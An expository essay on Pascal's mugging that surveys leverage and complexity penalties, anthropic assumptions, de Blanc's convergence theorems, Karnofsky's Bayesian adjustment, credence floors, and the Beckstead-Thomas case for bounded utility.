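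Each assumption has consequences that many people find hard to accept. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed in the 1980s. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. A randomly chosen human has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if there will be 200 billion in all, but a 1 in 2,000 chance if there will be 200 trillion. Anyone who reasons this way must therefore shift her odds by a factor of 1,000 towards the smaller total, and so towards an early end for humanity, before she considers any actual danger. Self-indication cancels this shift in the same way that it cancels the leverage penalty.

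Bostrom argues against self-indication by imagining physicists about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Self-indication also combines badly with priors based on description length. A short program can specify a world with 3↑↑↑↑3 observers, so weighting each world by its population gives an infinite total, and no rescaling will make the probabilities add up to 1. People who accept self-indication can correctly reply that expected utility theory has much the same trouble with vast numbers, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to use self-indication against the mugger.

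One argument for a penalty works on either assumption. Yudkowsky points out that in a large enough population, almost everyone who believes she can help a vast number of people will be hallucinating. Suppose one person in 10³⁰ hallucinates an offer like the mugger's. A world of N people then contains N/10³⁰ people who hallucinate the offer and at most 100 who really receive it. Even someone certain that the mugger's world exists should therefore put her chance of having received a real offer at no more than about 10³²/N. This caps the expected benefit at 10³² lives, however large N is. But an expected 10³² lives saved would still justify handing over a wallet, and the mugger could remove the cap by specifying that the people he saves never hallucinate.

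The penalty also applies to a bystander who overhears the conversation, even though he has no influence over anybody's fate. If the mugger's world contains 3↑↑↑↑3 people, hardly any of them are in this alley, and a random pick is about as unlikely to land on him as on the woman beside him. Being in the alley rather than among the multitude is improbable whether or not one has any power there.

### Yudkowsky's combined prior

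On its own, the leverage penalty does not justify refusing. If the victim puts the probability of saving 3↑↑↑3 people at exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, the mugger can point out that her $5 saves one life on average, which is a bargain. In a dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, she then asks him to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The smaller number is 500 times as probable, so the penny also saves one life on average, and she pays it. Her total expected value is also infinite, as it is under any prior that falls only in proportion to the size of the prize.

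Yudkowsky's remedy is to multiply the leverage penalty by a complexity penalty. If the shortest program that describes a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The prior probability of being responsible for N lives under that hypothesis is then at most

2⁻ᴷ × 100/N

Multiplying by N leaves at most 100 × 2⁻ᴷ lives. The weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, under the usual convention that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Her total expectation before any evidence therefore cannot exceed 100 lives. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, his offer is worth less than 10⁻²⁸ of a life. Naming a larger number does not raise that value, although it would under a complexity penalty alone.

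Yudkowsky also asked whether both penalties could hold in a single reality. He borrowed the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematically possible structure exists, and supposed that each structure receives an amount of "magical reality fluid" proportional to 2⁻ᴷ and divides it equally among its parts. He chose a silly name so that he wouldn't mistake his confusion for a solution. Under this scheme, each part of a structure with 3↑↑↑3 parts gets 1/(3↑↑↑3) of that structure's fluid. If the chance of being a particular part equals that part's share of all the fluid, the combined prior gives the true frequencies. This shows at most that the two penalties are consistent with each other. A reader objected that nobody can test this picture, and Yudkowsky replied that he was offering it as a model, not endorsing it.

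Yudkowsky was less comfortable with the state of mind that the prior produces. An agent with this prior responds to the strength of the mugger's evidence but ignores the number of lives he mentions. If the mugger tore open the sky, giving her evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion, she would hand over $5 while believing that the chance of it doing any good was about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky thought this less stupid than keeping the money, but it made him "a bit nervous". In her place, he would have concluded that the original prior was a mistake.

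Even so, he saw no better candidate for a prior. He described the proposal as recent and weak even by his own standards, and worried that it might have absurd consequences in other puzzles about one's place in the world. He first called the problem semi-open and later changed that to "wide-open". Hanson replied that he had not thought much about his suggestion when he made it. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but he expected people to come up with new scenarios in which it failed.

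### Pigs, long lives and infinite populations

Michael Vassar, another commenter on the original post, had already suggested one such scenario in 2007: the man with the button might threaten to create a factory farm containing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. Pigs can suffer, but they do not reason about whether to pay muggers. If the victim reasons as though she had been picked from all the beings who can ask such questions, that group excludes the pigs, so she can have power over any number of them without being an unusual member of the group.

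Bostrom's version raises a similar difficulty. His mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days of life. Only Pascal would benefit, so a penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't apply.

Yudkowsky's derivation can cover both cases if one counts events instead of people. He proposes a causal graph, in which each event is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. He argues that in a finite graph, a randomly chosen node should have at most a 100/3↑↑↑3 chance of having this kind of unique influence over 3↑↑↑3 others. Each pig's life consists of many events, as does each of Pascal's happy days. Pascal's decision is one event among at least 10¹⁸, so this penalty limits his expected gain to about 100 days. The complexity penalty then reduces that gain to far less than the one day his wallet is worth.

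The extension makes the argument less appealing. A person may not know which of many observers she is, which gives her a reason to treat herself as a random one, but she has no such uncertainty about whether she is an event in the life of a pig. Counting events also works only if no single event can be worth too much. The mugger could offer Pascal one day that is 10¹⁸ times as good as an ordinary happy day. A defender can reply that a brain of limited size has a limited range of experiences, so a day that good would need a vastly larger brain with vastly more going on in it. This claim about value is plausible for pleasure and pain, but a person who cares about something else, such as the beauty of a single object, may not accept it.

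Infinite populations are a more serious problem. The ledger argument depends on the fact that in a finite population people cannot, on average, hold more power over others than others hold over them. Suppose the members of an infinite population are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Person 1 controls the fates of persons 1,000,000 to 1,999,999, person 2 controls the fates of the next million, and so on. Everyone controls a million others, yet no one's fate is controlled by more than one person. The same arrangement works with 3↑↑↑↑3 in place of a million. In such a world enormous influence is not rare, so the penalty has no basis.

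Yudkowsky answers that if the trouble arises only with infinity, "maybe it’s infinity that has the problem". However, many cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously. Even a one in a billion credence that the universe is infinite and contains this sort of arrangement is far too high for a person to refuse the mugger.

He also mentions that an infinite world might divide its fluid unequally, in shares that add up to a finite amount. Each person then has a definite chance of being person 1, person 2 and so on, but whoever she is, she still controls 3↑↑↑↑3 others. The shares help only if they also determine how much each person matters, in which case people far down the list count for almost nothing. The value of a world is then an average of its members' lives, weighted by their shares, so it can't exceed the value of the best life. Anyone who accepts this no longer believes that value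 grows without limit, so she has changed her values as well as her prior.

### Is the penalty independent of the refusal?

Before Hanson or anyone else had suggested a penalty, Yudkowsky was already sure that he would not pay. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, he imagines the mugger asking whether he really puts the probability at about 1/3↑↑↑3. He answers that this "probably has to follow", given that he is keeping his $5. He is inferring a credence from a choice, just as with a fitted prior. His other reason is that expected utilities would not converge without a penalty, which is the argument from the possibility of choosing.

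Some of Yudkowsky's readers complained about this. One called the penalty an intelligent kludge for holding together a theory of belief and a theory of choice, at least one of which must be wrong. Another found it odd to look for a method that gives intuitively correct answers to thought experiments and then draw conclusions from it about what the universe must be like. Yudkowsky replied that the only constraint was that things converge, and that it was at least plausible that reality has to converge too.

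The history does not settle the matter. DiGiovanni allows a verdict to prompt a search for reasons, provided that each reason is convincing on its own. The ledger meets this standard because someone who had never heard of the mugging could check the counting. Self-sampling can meet it too. Carter used the same reasoning for a different purpose more than twenty years before the mugging appeared, and philosophers debate it using cases that don't involve a mugger.

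Whether a person's penalty is independent therefore depends on why she accepts self-sampling. If she accepts it for reasons unrelated to the mugging, she should also accept the thousandfold shift in the doomsday argument. If she rejects that shift but uses the same reasoning to divide the mugger's credibility by 3↑↑↑↑3, she has chosen her assumption to avoid paying him, and her prior is still fitted. The switch from people to events is suspect for the same reason, since there is little reason to make it except that it extends the penalty to pigs and long lives.

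A derived prior also has a weakness that a fitted prior lacks, because it can be no more certain than its premises. If she is 99% sure of self-sampling and leaves 1% for self-indication, and the mugger's story has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, before any leverage penalty, then averaging over the two assumptions keeps her credence in him from falling below about 8 × 10⁻³³, however many people he mentions. That is low enough for her to turn down a promise of 10¹⁸ lives, but a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ lives is still worth about 10⁶⁸ lives to her, so she pays. To refuse every offer, she would have to be completely certain of self-sampling, and the debate between the two assumptions comes nowhere near justifying that.

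## Low priors from simplicity, experience and the mugger's credibility

Someone who doubts self-sampling might first try to justify a low prior by appealing to simplicity. Occam's razor favours simple stories, and the mugger's is elaborate.

### Simplicity

The complexity penalty makes Occam's razor precise by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. The reason for halving is independent of Pascal's mugging, since the number of possible strings doubles with each extra bit and the weights must shrink at roughly this rate for their sum to stay finite.

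A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, or about 2³³². If the mugger promises to save a googol lives, the prior offsets his promise once the story takes about 332 bits to describe, which is about what 42 characters of typed text can hold. To offset a promise of a googolplex lives, the story would need to take about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe. But a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, so the mugger can raise his promise from a googol to a googolplex by adding a few symbols. If those symbols add 50 bits to the description, the prior falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵, while the promise grows by a factor of almost a googolplex.

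*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a program by Fabrice Bellard that is only 475 bytes (3,800 bits) long but computes the prime number 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1, which has more than two million digits. A promise to save that many lives is so large that a penalty of 2³⁸⁰⁰ hardly affects its value. Most numbers of that size have no short program, and a promise that named one of them would have a suitably tiny prior, but the mugger can choose a number that does have a short program.

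Gwern suspects that the problem comes from our notation. 3↑↑↑↑3 is short in ordinary mathematical notation but would be very long in some other languages, and he suggests that its average length over all languages is about 3↑↑↑↑3. This argument fails because any general-purpose programming language can run a translator for any other. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, then translating a description from ordinary notation adds at most about 10,000 bits to its length. A language could make 3↑↑↑↑3 extremely long only if its translator were extremely long too. Someone unsure which language to use should also average the probabilities, not the lengths. If she gives half her confidence to a language that describes the number in 100 bits, her average probability is at least 2⁻¹⁰¹, however long the description is in the other languages.

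### De Blanc's theorems

Harsher penalties for length fail too. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) considers an agent who feeds a number into an unknown environment and values the number that comes out. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits her observations so far.
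- Some computable rule takes the program for any such environment and returns a positive number that is no greater than its probability.
- Her utilities are at least as large, ignoring plus and minus signs, as some computable function that grows without limit.

The expected utility of every input she has not yet tried is then undefined. So if her utility function is computable, her expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

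The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Number all the programs, and let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n programs that halt. No computable function f can stay at or above B. If one did, somebody could write a program that looks up its own number, n, and outputs f(n) + 1. Since that program is among the first n, B(n) would be greater than f(n) after all. Every computable function therefore falls below B infinitely often.
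2. For each program that halts, construct the hypothesis that the environment has behaved as observed so far and will next deliver at least as much utility, good or bad, as the program's output.
3. By the second condition, there is a computable function q such that none of the first n hypotheses has a probability below 1/q(n).
4. B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 util each to the sum, in one direction or the other, so the sum cannot converge.

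A prior that divided a hypothesis's weight by a googolplex for each bit would still meet the second condition, because the penalty can be computed from the length. A prior based only on simplicity therefore can't keep expected utilities finite when utility is unbounded and computable. To keep them finite without ruling out any computable environment, a prior has to depend on how much utility each hypothesis involves, as the leverage penalty does. No general method can calculate that utility from a program's text, because it isn't always possible to tell whether the program will ever finish running.

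*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly and must choose a policy for the whole future. The agent's utility depends on an endless sequence of perceptions, and a program can find stretches of experience that guarantee arbitrarily high utility. Every policy's expected utility is then either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find stretches of experience that are arbitrarily bad, expected utility is undefined for every policy.

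De Blanc calls it philosophically questionable to make utility depend only on perceptions. It is like assuming that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and friends rather than about the people themselves. Bostrom's Pascal, who counts happy days of his own life, nearly fits the assumption. It doesn't fit someone who would pay to save people in another dimension whom she will never observe, so the theorem doesn't settle her case.

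De Blanc also suggests that the agent could consider fewer environments or have a utility function that no program can compute, but he thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

### Karnofsky's prior from experience

Experience gives a different reason for scepticism, since few actions turn out to have enormous effects. Holden Karnofsky developed this idea in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He objected to donors who multiply several rough guesses and rely on the result.

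He introduces the idea with BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by readers' reviews. The site treats every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, and a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88.

Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to the value of an act. Suppose a person's experience suggests that the values of possible acts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone tells her that a particular act is worth X. The error in this estimate is also normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. Bayes' rule then gives an average of 0 and X, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

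adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)

A mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore sets s equal to X, and the adjusted value becomes

X / (X² + 1)

The table compares this with a cruder form of caution, which is to give the estimate a 0.01% chance of being right and otherwise count the act as worthless.

| Estimate X | Value with a 0.01% chance of being right | Karnofsky's adjusted value |
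|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

Once X exceeds 1, larger claims are worth less, which matches Karnofsky's intuition that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and far more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3. For large X, the formula has the same effect as giving the mugger's promise a credence of about 1/X², so it resembles a fitted curve with an exponent of 2.

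However, the adjusted value falls only because Karnofsky combines the bell curve with the assumption that the error grows in step with the claim. If s stayed at 10 however large the claim, the adjusted value would be X/101, and a mugger could still make it as large as he liked.

### Objections to the bell curve

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013) is a long reply to Karnofsky, posted on LessWrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute funded the post and had a stake in the question, since it works on an existential risk.

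Kaas warns that an estimate may already include the estimator's prior, in which case adjusting it again would count the same doubt twice. Bostrom's Pascal multiplies the mugger's promise of 10¹⁸ happy days by a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and expects to gain 100 utils, so that figure already reflects his scepticism. Karnofsky's formula applies to the mugger's raw claim, not to Pascal's 100.

The choice of reference class is a more serious difficulty, and Karnofsky acknowledges it. One could compare a charity that treats children for worms with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. David Barry, a reader of the post, showed how much the result depends on the spread within the class. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, saving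 a life through a typical one costs about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, it costs about $260.

In the mugger's case, the reference class is supposed to be the acts of ordinary life. Kaas objects that these are a biased sample. A person mostly learns the results of acts whose effects are small enough to trace, and she never sees an effect that outlasts her. He argues that even seeing a million white swans in the northern hemisphere would not justify assigning a one-in-a-million chance to the first swan in the southern hemisphere being another colour.

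Everyday experience also provides little evidence about the tails, or far ends, of the curve. If none of 10,000 independent acts had a vast effect, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 acts of that kind do. The observations are equally compatible with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 and with one in a googolplex. Karnofsky's figures for huge claims come from the bell curve, whose tails are extremely thin. That curve is about 10²² times as high at its centre as it is 10 standard deviations away.

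Some observed large effects fit this curve badly. Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. A normal distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000 to a result more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 in 800 billion to one more than 7 above it.

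Kaas tries a power law instead, in which the chance of saving at least X lives for a million dollars is proportional to 1/X^1.5. With a minimum of 10 lives, the chance of saving at least 1,000 is 1 in 1,000, and for 100,000 it is one in a million. The tail is thin enough to keep the expected number of lives saved finite, but far thicker than a bell curve's.

Karnofsky thought his conclusions would also hold if the logarithm of an act's value were normally distributed, but that again depends on the error in the estimates. Suppose the natural logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The adjusted value of a claim of X is then about 1.28 × √X, so a claim of 1,000 is worth about 41 and a claim of 10¹⁸ is worth about 1.3 billion. This growth stops only if we also assume that bigger claims are wrong by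 ever bigger factors. That assumption is plausible for muggers, but it is a judgement about their reliability that we can't derive from the value of everyday acts.

In the comments on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that one should move rough estimates towards a prior, but denied that a normal or log-normal prior is right for the mugger. He noted that even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes doesn't fit a log-normal curve exactly, since some programmes do net harm and others save more money than they cost.

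Karnofsky argues partly from his intuitions about which decisions are reasonable. He wrote that he had more confidence in his intuitions than in his formal framework, and that he would probably keep his objection even if the framework proved flawed. He thought the crucial question was whether the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, and he expected any prior for which it doesn't to have strange and problematic implications. Someone who rejects a prior for that reason is fitting the prior to their intuitions about decisions. Kaas replies that a probability "has to come from a model of the world", not from whether it leads to reasonable-sounding decisions.

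In the comments on *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky said he did not think priors rule out very high expected values. He held that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. This view is sensible for charities, but it does not guarantee that one can refuse every mugger.

### The mugger's credibility

Baumann's defence of Pascal depends on the man making the promise. The more he promises, the less Pascal should believe him.

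*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that larger promises are less credible when the mugger offers money, but not when he offers magic. A man with 100 livres cannot pay 20,000, but a power that could give Pascal one extra happy day might just as easily give him a quadrillion. Pascal's credence would then depend on how likely the man is to have that power, not on how much he offers.

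One reader defended Baumann by arguing that even if Pascal gives only a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that the man is a magician who will keep any promise, he should expect the man to probably succeed if he promises only an easy card trick. The chance that the man keeps his promise therefore clearly depends on what he promises. Another reader answered that people can do card tricks without magic. The chance that this man will do one by magic is still tiny, and only magic could deliver the happy days. The example shows that promises that need magic are less credible than those that don't, but not that credence keeps falling as magical promises grow.

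A better reason for doubt is that a liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one. The strength of this reason depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the chance that an honest man would make the offer divided by the chance that a liar would.

Suppose Pascal starts with his odds of 10⁻¹⁶ and thinks half of all liars would offer 10¹⁸ happy days, but only one in 1,000 honest Operators would. Hearing the offer divides the odds by 500, to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The promise is then worth 0.2 utils, so he can keep his wallet. Given these figures, which aren't extreme, Baumann's point is enough to answer Bostrom's last offer.

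The mugger's low credibility is a weaker reason to refuse larger promises, because the chance that a liar makes a particular offer can't exceed 1. If one honest Operator in a billion would offer a googolplex of happy days, the offer divides the odds that the mugger is an honest Operator by at most a billion. That leaves the odds at 10⁻²⁵ or higher, so Pascal should pay. He should refuse every offer, however large, only if he thinks that honest offers become rarer, compared with dishonest ones, at least as fast as the sums grow.

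We might also expect honest and dishonest muggers to name the same numbers, because an honest Operator who needs the wallet has to overcome Pascal's doubts just as a liar does. Bostrom's mugger chose 10¹⁸ because Pascal had stated a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, and an honest man could have done the same calculation. If both would have chosen that number, Pascal learns nothing from it about whether the mugger is honest.

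Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a mugger whose honesty hardly matters because he relies on research about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He argues from plausible facts about the distant future and realistic, though tiny, credences that everyday actions might affect it. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's future could contain 10³⁰ lives and that handing over a wallet has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of preserving it. The expected benefit is then 10¹⁰ lives. Even if Pascal thinks the mugger is thoroughly dishonest, he still has to say which of the two figures is wrong.

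This defeats Baumann's defence, because the mugger doesn't make up the size of the future and others can check his evidence. But he can't name whatever number he likes, so refusing him requires a low credence in one particular claim about our influence, not a credence that keeps falling as the number grows. Refusing him is also less obviously correct, since his argument resembles ones that many people accept for trying to prevent disasters.

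### Gwern's uncomputability argument

Baumann wants Pascal to hear the offer before he assigns it a probability. Gwern argues that Pascal must, because nobody could compute the probability in advance. The mugger might be a machine running any program. To calculate, before hearing the offer, how likely the mugger is to keep his promise, Pascal would need to know what fraction of such programs keep their promises. Gwern compares this fraction to Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. He concludes that an acceptable decision procedure can't require such a number, and that the probability must depend on the details of the offer.

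If this argument worked, it would also rule out having a probability after the offer, because it is just as hard to compute whether an unknown program will deliver 10¹⁸ happy days as whether it will keep some unspecified promise. Computing whether a plumber will come on Tuesday would be equally hard if he too might be running any program, yet people form reasonable credences about plumbers without solving such problems.

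A number that nobody can compute exactly may still be easy to bound. For example, you can get a lower bound on Chaitin's constant by running many programs for a while and adding up the weights of those that have halted. The mugger needs only a lower bound. Suppose a 200-bit program describes a world that fits everything Pascal has seen and in which the man keeps any promise he makes. On a simplicity prior, the chance that he is truthful is then at least 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so any promise above about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ utils is worth more than the wallet.

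Gwern also draws a more modest conclusion, that every agent must have a faulty prior and should choose one whose mistakes do the least damage. He therefore chooses a prior that falls in proportion to the reward. But this is a fitted prior, chosen for the decisions it produces, and uncomputability is no independent reason to think it accurate.

### A floor under the credence

A doubt about any of these derivations can limit how low a person's credence falls, as a 1% doubt about self-sampling did for the leverage penalty. Suppose that, after hearing the promise, she gives a weight of e to some hypothesis on which the mugger pays with probability q, whatever he has promised. Then, for every N,

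p(N) ≥ e × q

If paying costs c utils, any promise larger than c/(e × q) is worth accepting.

Suppose she is almost certain that credence should fall as 1/N², but gives a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ to the possibility that the size of the promise makes no difference, and in that case she would put the chance of payment at 10⁻¹⁶. Her credence then never falls below 10⁻²⁶, however large the promise is.

| Promise in utils | Value on her main theory | Value from the 10⁻¹⁰ doubt | At a cost of 1 util |
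|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻²³ | refuse |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | refuse |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ | 1 | about break-even |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10,000 | pay |

Her main theory handles Bostrom's offer easily, but her small doubt about that theory determines her choice once the promise exceeds about 10²⁶. Making the main theory more sceptical would not change this. Halving her doubt would not change it either, because the mugger could double his promise.

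The discussion of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* includes a variation that makes the difficulty clearer, in which a "Reformed Mugger" asks for nothing and offers a person whatever amount of utility she requests. If her credence that the mugger will deliver never falls below some positive floor, every larger request has higher expected utility, so no request is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a simplicity prior to maximise expected utility. With some utility functions, AIXI should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step.

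To ensure that a best policy exists, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future hardly affect total utility. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, continuity also implies that its utility is bounded.

Someone with a fitted prior has to remove the floor, and she can do this in two ways. The first is to give zero weight to every hypothesis on which the chance of payment does not fall as the promise grows. This violates regularity, the requirement that every genuine possibility get a probability above zero. An Operator who can supply any finite amount of utility is bizarre but not contradictory, so it seems to be a genuine possibility.

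Or she can let e shrink as the promise grows, so that e × q × N never exceeds c. But Bayes' rule limits how much hearing a number can lower e. If the hypothesis gave the mugger a one in a billion chance of naming 3↑↑↑↑3, then hearing him name it can lower e by a factor of at most a billion. To get e low enough, she must start by giving the hypothesis a weight of around one over 3↑↑↑↑3, or else hold that even on this hypothesis he had almost no chance of saying those six symbols. Simplicity, experience and the possibility that he is lying don't support either claim, so her only reason for making it is that she means to refuse.

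A participant in the same LessWrong discussion proposed making this requirement an "Anti-Mugging Axiom". For any given state of knowledge, probability times utility would have to stay below some limit for all possible events. Another reader asked how high the limit should be, since a limit worth 20 happy years would still let a mugger take almost everything a person owned. The first participant also considered a single limit for all states of knowledge. He rejected it because, if utility is unbounded, it would prevent an agent from ever believing in some very large benefits, even if they were real.

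## Changing the values or the decision rule instead of the prior

Every low prior considered so far justifies refusing to pay by making the mugger's claim improbable. None of them helps when nobody doubts the mugger, a case DiGiovanni describes in *How to not do decision theory backwards*.

### An honest mugger with a trillion-sided die

In DiGiovanni's thought experiment, a mugger gives a woman conclusive proof that everything he says is true. He knows that if she walks away, she will give $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, and he asks for that money instead. In return, he will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it lands on seven, turn the whole accessible universe into a utopia. DiGiovanni designed the case to exclude distractions, such as the suspicion that the mugger made up the probability, and he expects readers will still feel they shouldn't pay.

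Suppose her donation would save about one life. Paying then has the higher expected value if the utopia is worth more than a trillion lives saved, roughly ten times the number of people born so far. If the universe has room for 10³⁰ happy lives and each counts as much as a life saved, her $5,000 buys an expected 10¹⁸ of them.

She can't refuse by appealing to a low prior, because the chance of a seven is one in a trillion whatever she believed beforehand. Defenders of the dogmatic response concede this.

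They lose little by conceding this if paying for the roll seems reasonable on reflection. But someone who would refuse the die as firmly as she would refuse Bostrom's mugger has to change her values or her decision rule, which may make a fitted prior unnecessary. If she decides that no outcome is more than a trillion times as good as saving a life, she can refuse the die. She can also refuse to pay Bostrom's mugger the same $5,000 while keeping her credence at 10⁻¹⁶, since a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of something worth a trillion lives is worth only a ten-thousandth of a life.

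### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas use a deathbed story to show how hard it is to avoid gambles like the die. God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of only 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

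| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 of them, she has exchanged a certain year of life for a ticket that almost certainly doesn't work, and she dies that night.

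Beckstead and Thomas turn this story into a proof that anyone's ranking of gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Timidity.** However strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there is some payoff x and some slight decrease that no increase in the payoff could make up for.
- **Recklessness.** For any sure payoff and any probability above zero, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better.
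- **Non-transitivity.** Some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof starts with a guaranteed finite payoff. If the woman isn't timid, then under some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. A finite number of slight decreases can bring the probability from 1 down to any level above zero, so she can reach a one in a trillion chance through a series of trades that she sees as improvements. If her preferences are transitive, she must also prefer the last gamble to the guaranteed payoff, which makes her reckless.

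The proof doesn't depend on maximising expected utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's rival theory, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. For a long shot, this amounts to replacing the probability of winning with a smaller number. But that number is still above zero, so unless the cautious person's utility has an upper bound, a big enough prize makes up for the reduction and she is reckless too.

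Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, although they think it is fair to take the idea more seriously given the problems with the alternatives. Someone who accepts every trade and still prefers her original ticket to the last one is easy to exploit. The devil can lead her through the trades, sell her original ticket back to her for a fee, and start again.

### How a low prior stops the trades

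A fitted prior would have kept the dying woman from making most of these trades. Suppose her credence in a ticket for N years can't exceed 10⁶/N², whatever odds the devil states. For 1,000 years the limit is 1, so she believes him and makes the first three trades. The fourth ticket promises 10,000 years, but her credence in it is at most 1%, so it is worth at most 100 expected years. She already holds a ticket worth 997, so she stops.

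Her preferences are still reckless, even though she looks timid. By her own estimate, the fourth trade would have cut her chance from 99.7% to 1%, so she hasn't declined a slight decrease in probability. If the devil could prove his odds, she would make all 50,000 trades. Her prior therefore doesn't affect the theorem.

### A limit on value

Bounding utility makes a person timid, because once a payoff is close enough to the bound, no larger payoff can justify even a small extra risk. Kokotajlo, like Savage, prefers bounded utility as a solution. He suggests, for example, that saving 10 to the 10 to the 10 to the 10 lives might be only 10¹⁰⁰ times as good as saving one. Saving more lives is always better, but each additional life adds less.

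One simple curve of this kind is

u(N) = B × N / (N + B)

where N is the number of happy days or lives and B is the bound. While N is small compared with B, the utility is almost exactly N. When N equals B, it is half of B, and it never reaches B however large N becomes.

The bound B solves the problem that the derived priors could not. Even if Pascal's credence stays at some floor q however much the mugger promises, no promise is worth more than q × B, so he can refuse them all if B is no greater than c/q, where c is the value of his wallet. Bostrom's Pascal, with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and a wallet worth 1 util, can refuse under any bound up to 10¹⁶ utils. But the bound has to be fairly low. If it were Kokotajlo's 10¹⁰⁰, a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of approaching it would still be worth about 10⁸⁴ times as much as saving a life.

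There is a good argument for a bound that doesn't mention muggers. Take a sure payoff of 1 util and construct a series of prizes, each large enough to make a small chance of it better than the previous prize for certain:

- A 1/2 chance of 4 utils has an expected value of 2, so it is better than 1 for certain.
- A 1/4 chance of 32 utils has an expected value of 8, so it is better than 4 for certain.
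- A 1/8 chance of 512 utils has an expected value of 64, so it is better than 32 for certain.

A reckless person can continue this series forever. A single gamble can combine the chances, paying the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on. This gamble is at least as good as the 1/8 chance of 512 utils alone, so it is better than 32 utils for certain. The same reasoning applies to every other prize, so the gamble is better than any prize it can pay.

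Beckstead and Thomas point out that this conflicts with the very plausible principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. When the gamble is compared with itself, the principle implies that it is better than itself. A reckless person must give up either this principle or the even more plausible one that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Someone with bounded utility can keep both, because after a few more steps the next prize would have to exceed her bound.

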